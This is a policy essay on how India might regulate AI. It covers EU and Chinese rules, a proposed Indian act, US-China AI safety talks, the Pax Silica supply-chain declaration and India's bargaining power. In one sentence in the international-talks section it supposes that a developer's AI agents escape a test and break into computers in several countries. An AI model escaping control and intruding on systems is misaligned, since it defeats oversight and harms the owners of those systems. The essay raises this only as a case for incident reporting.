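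An Indian law could deal with this by making duties grow with risk and size, but the threshold would need to be chosen carefully. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Sarvam's reported allocation of 4,096 H100 chips for six months could perform about 2.5 × 10^25 if the chips ran at 40 per cent of their top speed throughout. A real training run would use only part of that, but a start-up whose models are well short of the frontier could still come close to a limit that Europe wrote for the largest developers. India would therefore do better to consider what a model can do as well as the computing power used to train it.

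The government may not treat Indian and foreign models equally. In November it was likely to ask critical sectors such as defence and aerospace to put Indian models first and avoid foreign frontier systems, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). The American withdrawal of June 2026 partly justifies this, since an aircraft maker shouldn't depend on a model that Washington can switch off. But buying Indian models protects supply and doesn't by itself improve safety, and an untested Indian model in a defence network could be more dangerous than a well-tested foreign one.

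### What India could take from Europe and China

India's own binding AI rules resemble China's, which Carnegie India (2024) described as specific to particular technologies. They single out synthetic media.

| | European Union | China | India's synthetic-content rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Developers and users of AI, including foreign ones whose systems or results reach the EU | Companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | Platforms and tools that host or create synthetic content |
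| What triggers a duty | A risky use, or supplying a general-purpose model | Launching a public service, with more duties if it can influence public opinion | Realistic synthetic audio, images or video |
| Who enforces | National authorities, and the European Commission for general-purpose models | The Cyberspace Administration of China, with other ministries | MeitY and other authorities, and courts once a platform loses safe harbour |

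Under the European act, the duties attached to the lending assistant would depend on its use. If it only explained loans, the main duty would be to tell borrowers they were talking to a machine. If it judged whether they could repay, it would count as high-risk and need documented risk controls, logs and human oversight. This distinction would suit an application-led industry because a company usually knows what its product is for, even if it can't inspect the model.

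Europe has had trouble carrying out its plan, though. The high-risk duties for uses such as lending and recruitment were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force six days earlier moved them to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A major reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies would use to comply weren't ready.

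The postponement of the high-risk duties is a reason for India to write its tests first. It doesn't show that binding rules don't work, because those duties haven't taken effect yet. The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images of people, so European lawmakers were still willing to act quickly where the harm was obvious.

Europe mixes the two kinds of rule for general-purpose models, an approach PTI's speakers might like. The act sets binding duties, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet them. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the act still binds both companies. If they had refused to sign the White House accord, they would have had no such duties.

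China comes closer to the pharmaceutical model. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithm before launching a public chatbot that could influence opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies should keep at least 2,000 test questions, and their chatbots should refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of the questions they are not supposed to answer. Regulators can have non-compliant foreign services blocked.

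So numerical tests before launch are possible. But much of the Chinese testing covers speech the state forbids, including political speech, and such tests are easy to specify because the state decides which answers are wrong. India could borrow the idea of a minimum score in each language, but if officials also wrote the list of forbidden questions, critics of India's three-hour removal deadline would have good reason to worry.

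### A proposal for an Indian act

*From Guidelines to Law* (Pattanaik, 2026) starts with a widow in Hyderabad. She lost her family's subsidised rice because the Telangana government's computer system, Samagra Vedika, confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner of a similar name. The system dropped thousands of families, who then had to prove they were poor. No law required an official to explain the decision or review it.

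Pattanaik proposes an act that sorts AI by risk, as Europe's does, builds on India's public digital systems, and holds the state to the same standard as business. Nearly all of India's existing AI measures apply to platforms and private companies. They also rest mostly on rules that a ministry can issue or withdraw without a vote in Parliament. In March 2024 MeitY told companies that they needed permission to release "unreliable" AI models, then dropped the requirement about two weeks later after the industry protested.

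That episode supports Pattanaik's point about ministries, but it also shows the danger of fixing rules in an act. The permission rule was bad because nobody had defined "unreliable", and India dropped it quickly because Parliament hadn't passed it.

Policy Circle's *India could lead a third way in AI governance* calls for strict rules, set in advance, for AI used in elections, biometric surveillance, credit and welfare, and light rules for low-risk uses. The law would emphasize transparency and explanations from companies over control of content.

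Together, the two proposals would have helped the widow a good deal. Before using the system, the department would have had to test it on a sample of families and count how often it merged two people with similar names. This kind of error rate is easy to measure, unlike the chance that a frontier model will do something nobody imagined. The department would also have had to tell her the reason for the decision and have an official check the match before her rice stopped.

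The White House accord would not have helped her, because no frontier model was involved. An Indian law could also fail to protect her if it defined AI as chatbots and image generators. The consultation paper should ask about the government's own use of AI, but Vaishnaw's announcements do not make clear whether it will.

### The case against legislating now

Indian technology laws last a long time. In 2024 ThePrint noted that the new telecom act followed a Telegraph Act of 1885, and asked whether India could wait decades to correct a mistake. ThePrint preferred technical standards, which experts can revise faster. Europe's amendment shows that a legislature can change course within two years, but India has kept its Information Technology Act since 2000 and is still discussing how to replace it.

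A law can partly avoid this problem by setting out the duty and leaving the details to a regulator. India already does this with cyber incidents, for which CERT-In set the six-hour deadline. But this gives officials more discretion, which Pattanaik objects to.

Another argument is that existing law may cover more than people think. On 30 October the Data Security Council of India, an industry body set up by Nasscom, published a guide to liability for AI agents. The guide proposes no new standards but shows how established legal doctrines apply when several suppliers contribute to one system, according to Rediff's *DSCI Releases India-Focused AI Liability Guide For Agentic AI* (2026). This could help a lender and its suppliers decide in advance who pays for a mistake. But borrowers would still have to sue to recover their losses, and few would do so over a few thousand rupees.

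Sector regulators can also act without waiting for Parliament. TRAI released its draft guidelines for telecom companies on the same day, and *TRAI & AI* (Rai, 2026) presents them as a roadmap for AI governance in India. TRAI understands phone networks better than a new AI authority would. But if a phone company's helpline and a private tutoring app used the same faulty voice model, TRAI could address only the helpline, and the tutoring app has no obvious regulator.

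These arguments are good reasons not to pass a long act full of technical requirements in 2027. They are much weaker against a short act that makes companies and government departments report serious AI failures in any sector, because such a duty doesn't require an agreed test of whether a model is safe.

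## India's part in international talks on AI safety

Officials would learn about AI failures in India through an Indian reporting law, but most of the strongest models come from the United States and China, whose governments have begun to discuss AI risks with each other. On 7 October 2026, at the India Mobile Congress in New Delhi, Sudeep Shrivastava of the IndiaAI Mission said India should be part of such discussions. He is a joint secretary at MeitY, so his remarks carried some official weight, although they were not a formal government position.

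Business Standard reported that Shrivastava said AI safety rules should come from a consultation that includes other countries and India, "one of the leaders of Global South." He did not want the US and China to write the rules alone. Both incidents he cited, the release of Mythos and the break-in at Hugging Face, began at American companies.

India has rejected a treaty drafted by two leading powers before. In 1967 the US and the Soviet Union put forward matching drafts of a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. India refused to sign the final version, which let five countries keep their weapons and prohibited all others from getting any. AI rules written by the two leading countries could also protect their lead, for example by requiring tests that only the largest developers can afford. India was able to build its own bomb after rejecting the treaty, but it would find it much harder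 to build its own frontier model.

### What the United States and China agreed

Shrivastava was responding to Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported that the two governments would set up a way to communicate about AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing called it the "AI Dialogue", according to the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

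China and the US had held their first AI dialogue earlier that month as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The same officials could therefore be discussing AI safety alongside tariffs and chip exports, which gives each side a reason to trade concessions on one issue for concessions on another. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

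On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described what he expected from the next round of US-China talks, in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he said the two sides would compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command, and would have a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents.

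The result was much narrower. Bessent said after the meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He did not describe any agreement on testing models before release.

Even the military promise is vague. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, but then spoke only of "major" military operations. A drone strike on a single vehicle might fall under the first version but not the second. India has a disputed border with China, so it has an interest in which version is right. But India has itself been wary of international rules on military AI. In December 2023 it was one of a few countries that voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, because it wanted to keep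 the subject in an older forum in Geneva.

The incident channel may prove more useful, but two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the public statements still did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

The two presidents also disagreed publicly about AI regulation. In Shenzhen, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump told the APEC leaders that the US opposed "any form of robust regulation" and would not allow it, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). But he conceded that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

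Shrivastava's fear that the United States and China would write the world's AI safety rules was therefore premature, since they had barely written any even for themselves. But India still loses something by being outside the talks. If an American developer's agents escaped from a test and broke into computers in several countries, the United States would have a channel for telling China, which it has agreed to set up, but no publicly known equivalent for telling India. India could ask both governments to report such incidents to CERT-In through a similar channel, without waiting for agreement on what a safe model is.

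India is not a member of APEC, so it had no seat at the Shenzhen summit either. It belongs to the G20, whose leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. Trump and Xi are due to meet again there, but AsiaOne reports that their unfinished business is mostly about tariffs.

### Where India already has a voice

India takes part in several international forums on AI. None of them can make a developer do anything.

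| Forum | US and China | What it can produce | India's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Both attend | Declarations and company promises | Host in February 2026 |
| Global Partnership on AI | US only | Research, shared principles and definitions | Founding member; chair in 2024 |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to both | Discussion and a summary of it | Sent a minister to the first meeting |
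| Network of AI safety institutes | US only | Joint tests and testing methods | Absent from the published joint tests |
| US–China dialogue | Both | Warnings and understandings between the two | None |

India had the most influence at the AI Impact Summit, because the host largely sets the agenda. More than 80 countries, including the US and China, endorsed its closing declaration. That was a diplomatic success, since the US had refused to sign the declaration at the previous summit, in Paris. But the New Delhi declaration contained only voluntary measures, which probably made it easier to sign.

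The first summit in the series, held in Britain in 2023, concentrated on catastrophic risks from frontier models. In National Herald's *Is India ready for AI?*, the lawyer Nandita Haksar writes that the New Delhi summit moved the focus from AI safety to development. She argues that the government should have built a strong legal framework before encouraging big technology companies to invest in Indian data centres. India's shift to development made sense for a country that wants AI in its clinics and farms. But India had used its turn as host mainly for topics other than safety, and eight months later an Indian official was asking for a place in safety talks.

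The most useful safety result for India was in the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments. Besides sharing anonymised data on how people use AI, the companies promised to strengthen their testing across languages and cultures. The testing promise is close to what Amit Khanna asked for in the PTI report, and foreign developers have already agreed to it. It doesn't specify which languages or how many prompts they must test, or whether they must publish the results. MeitY could ask each company for its refusal rates in Telugu and Kannada before the next summit, which Switzerland is due to host in 2027.

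The Global Partnership on AI, which attracts less attention, merged with the OECD's AI work in 2024. India's governance guidelines already use the OECD's definition of an AI incident. India isn't an OECD member, but the partnership gives it a say in such definitions. Velamakanni named the partnership as a body India could build on. It is a good place to agree on what an incident report should contain, but it can't settle anything between the two leading AI countries because China isn't a member.

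The UN forum has the widest membership. Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, spoke for India at its first meeting in Geneva in July 2026. According to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026), he said AI governance should preserve human oversight and human rights and prevent misuse. He also said countries of the Global South must close their "glaring capacity gaps" before they can take a meaningful part.

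Singh called the Geneva meeting a deciding forum, but the General Assembly resolution behind it provides only for discussion and for a separate panel of scientists to assess the evidence. Neither the meeting nor the panel can impose rules, and the US and China can attend and then negotiate elsewhere.

His point about capacity is stronger, and it applies to India too. Members of the network of AI safety institutes gain influence largely by running tests, as Singapore did with the joint multilingual test. India's institute still did not formally exist in October, so it could hardly have led such a test.

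India would have plenty to contribute to such tests. Haksar cites a *Times of India* report about a test in which a researcher gave OpenAI's GPT-4 two invented names and a list of professions. The model assigned scientist, dentist and financial analyst to Usha Bansal, and manual scavenger, plumber and construction worker to Pinki Ahirwar. It had no information except the names, but Indian surnames often indicate caste. Indian companies that screen job applicants would benefit from a test for caste bias.

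### A domestic commitment as a building block

Velamakanni wanted an Indian commitment to become a building block for a global understanding. *The door is open*, a September 2026 column in the Hindustan Times, had similarly argued that India should shape AI safety in a way that helps Indians and sets an example for other emerging economies.

Neither explains in detail how a national commitment becomes an international one. The most plausible way is for other countries to adopt parts of it. Suppose India publishes a form for reporting AI incidents and a set of safety tests in ten languages. If Indonesia, Brazil and Kenya adopt the same form and add their own languages to the tests, a developer could test once and use the results in all four countries, which together have about two billion people. A developer would also find it harder to ignore a request from all four than from Kenya alone.

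This would also give India something to offer in negotiations. An official with two years of incident reports and a working test in Odia could show others what has gone wrong and how to measure it, rather than only demanding to be consulted and depending on the hosts' goodwill.

Velamakanni's other condition, that safety measures must not cut off the Global South from frontier models, is harder to write into an agreement because people lose access for different reasons. A developer may hold back a model it considers dangerous, as Anthropic did with Mythos. A government may impose export controls. A company may decide that complying with a country's rules is not worth the effort.

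In 2024 Meta said it would not release new image-capable Llama models in the European Union, a richer market than India, because it found the regulatory situation there too unpredictable. Badly written Indian rules could likewise cause the loss of access that Velamakanni wants to prevent. Clear duties with plenty of notice would reduce this risk, as would adopting tests that developers already run elsewhere.

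A global understanding could include early access for national response teams and a warning period before a model becomes unavailable. India would have to raise the warning period directly with the US government. An agreement it signed in November 2026 might give it a chance to do so.

### The declaration on AI supply chains

On 15 November India, the US and eight other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The Hitavada's *India, 9 nations sign deal for super intelligence supply chains* (2026) lists the others as Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The ten countries signed it at a meeting of Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that want to secure the supply of everything needed to build AI, from minerals to electricity.

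India joined Pax Silica in February, during its own AI summit. Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* reported that Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads the initiative, said then that its members were saying no to "weaponised dependency". Four months later, the American order against two of Anthropic's models showed Indian customers that depending on a friendly country also has risks.

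The November declaration commits India to working with the other signatories to identify and protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. According to Makhana Mornings' *India’s new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026), it covers software, materials, technical knowledge, energy, communications and ports, but contains no Indian funding, list of banned suppliers or automatic access to controlled technology. It does not name China, although Deccan Chronicle's *India Joins US-Led Pact on AI Supply Chains* (2026) placed the signing in the context of US–China rivalry.

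The declaration is about securing supplies and has little to do with how safely a model behaves. A reliable chip supply does not prevent a model from giving dangerous medical advice in Marathi. The original *Pax Silica Declaration* calls trustworthy AI systems "essential" to its members' security and prosperity, but this general phrase is not a safety rule.

The two subjects overlap on theft and misuse. Deccan Chronicle reports that working groups will help protect critical technologies from unauthorised access. If those technologies include frontier models, the groups could discuss how to stop criminals from stealing a model's weights. This would be good for safety, but the same discussion could also lead members to restrict who may use the strongest models, which could hurt other developing countries most.

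India would then be in an awkward position. Shrivastava described it as a leader of the Global South, but most of those countries are outside Pax Silica. If India accepts tighter controls in return for better access for itself, Kenya or Bangladesh could reasonably make the same complaint about India that Shrivastava made about the US and China. If India instead uses its membership to argue for wider access, it could help countries outside the group.

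The agreement does not prevent India from writing its own AI law or joining safety talks with China. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean reports that critics call the group non-binding, unfocused and centred on the US, but still considers it well placed compared with similar groupings. A loose agreement leaves India largely free to act, but it also gives India no firm right to chips or models. The working groups would be a good place for India to ask for notice before any future withdrawal, because the US government leads them and also decides on American export controls.

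### What India can bargain with

India's best asset in these talks is its number of users. In February 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that 100 million people in India used ChatGPT every week, more than in any country except the US. But many of them pay nothing. In November 2025 OpenAI began giving Indians a free year of one of its paid plans, which suggests that it wanted them more as future customers than for immediate revenue. A developer that hopes to earn money from these users later has a reason to stay on good terms with the Indian government.

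India has already used access to its market to change the behaviour of large American companies. In 2018 the Reserve Bank of India ordered payment companies to store Indian payment data in India. In 2021 it found that Mastercard had not complied and barred the company from taking on new Indian customers. Mastercard then moved to comply, and the central bank lifted the ban in June 2022.

The order worked because the duty was specific and the central bank could check compliance. The penalty also hurt Mastercard without stopping existing customers from using their cards. An AI regulator could similarly bar a developer from signing up new Indian banks until it agrees to report serious failures. The comparison is limited because Indian banks could switch to issuing Visa cards or cards from India's own RuPay network, whereas a bank that needs the best model for finding software flaws may have only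 one or two suppliers.

India's engineers give it less bargaining power than might be expected from their number. The country has one of the world's largest populations of software developers, and American AI companies hire many of them. But the government can't withhold their labour in a dispute, and some would move abroad if it tried. They would help India more by building tests and checking incidents, which would make its AI safety institute worth consulting.

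Foreign investment gives both the investor and the Indian government some bargaining power. In October 2025, Google announced that it would spend 15 billion US dollars over five years on an AI hub in Visakhapatnam, India. Before construction, Google can threaten to build elsewhere. Once the data centre is built, Google can't easily move it and needs good relations with Indian officials for years.

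India is weakest in chips. Its public computing pool runs on American-designed processors, and the US can attach conditions to their sale and use. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese customers rent in data centres outside China, AsiaOne reported. Such rules could determine whom an Indian data centre may serve, even though India had no vote on them. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that chips and export controls remained in dispute between Washington and Beijing, so a bargain between them could change the restrictions again.

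This combination gives India a good chance of getting developers to test in Indian languages, report failures and name a responsible person in the country, because these are small burdens compared with losing Indian customers. India has much less chance of deciding when a company may train a more powerful model, because few of the people who make that decision need anything from India urgently enough to let it slow them down.

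### Whether separate national frameworks make common rules harder

One objection to an Indian framework is that every country could make the same case for its own. Developers would face dozens of overlapping tests, and officials who had spent years on a national system would be reluctant to give it up for a common one. Small developers would suffer most, including Indian companies that want to sell abroad.

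The amount of extra work depends on how much the tests have in common. If 30 countries each required a developer to run 1,000 safety prompts, separate tests would need 30,000 prompts. If 800 of those prompts could be the same everywhere, the developer could run them once and add 200 local ones for each country, for a total of 6,800. This would cut the developer's work by more than three-quarters, and India would keep its questions about caste and Aadhaar.

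India's limit for reporting cyber incidents is six hours, while the EU's AI Act will generally allow 15 days for serious incidents involving high-risk AI. This difference is a fairly small problem, because a company can meet both deadlines by reporting early. Conflicting duties are worse, for example if one country requires companies to keep chat records that another requires them to delete. Different definitions also do lasting damage, because nobody can combine databases built on them.

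India has avoided some of this by borrowing the OECD's definition and adopting international technical standards. The most distinctive parts of its framework concern India's languages, public digital systems and social categories, which a common rule would have to leave to each country anyway.

The objection also depends on common rules being available. While the American president opposes "robust regulation" of any kind, India might wait years for a global safety treaty, so it would not be abandoning one by writing its own rules. The danger is more that India will add its own tests for risks such as bioweapons, which hardly differ between countries. MeitY could limit this by asking in its consultation paper which foreign test results and audits India should accept, and what foreign auditors would have to show before an Indian regulator relied on their work.
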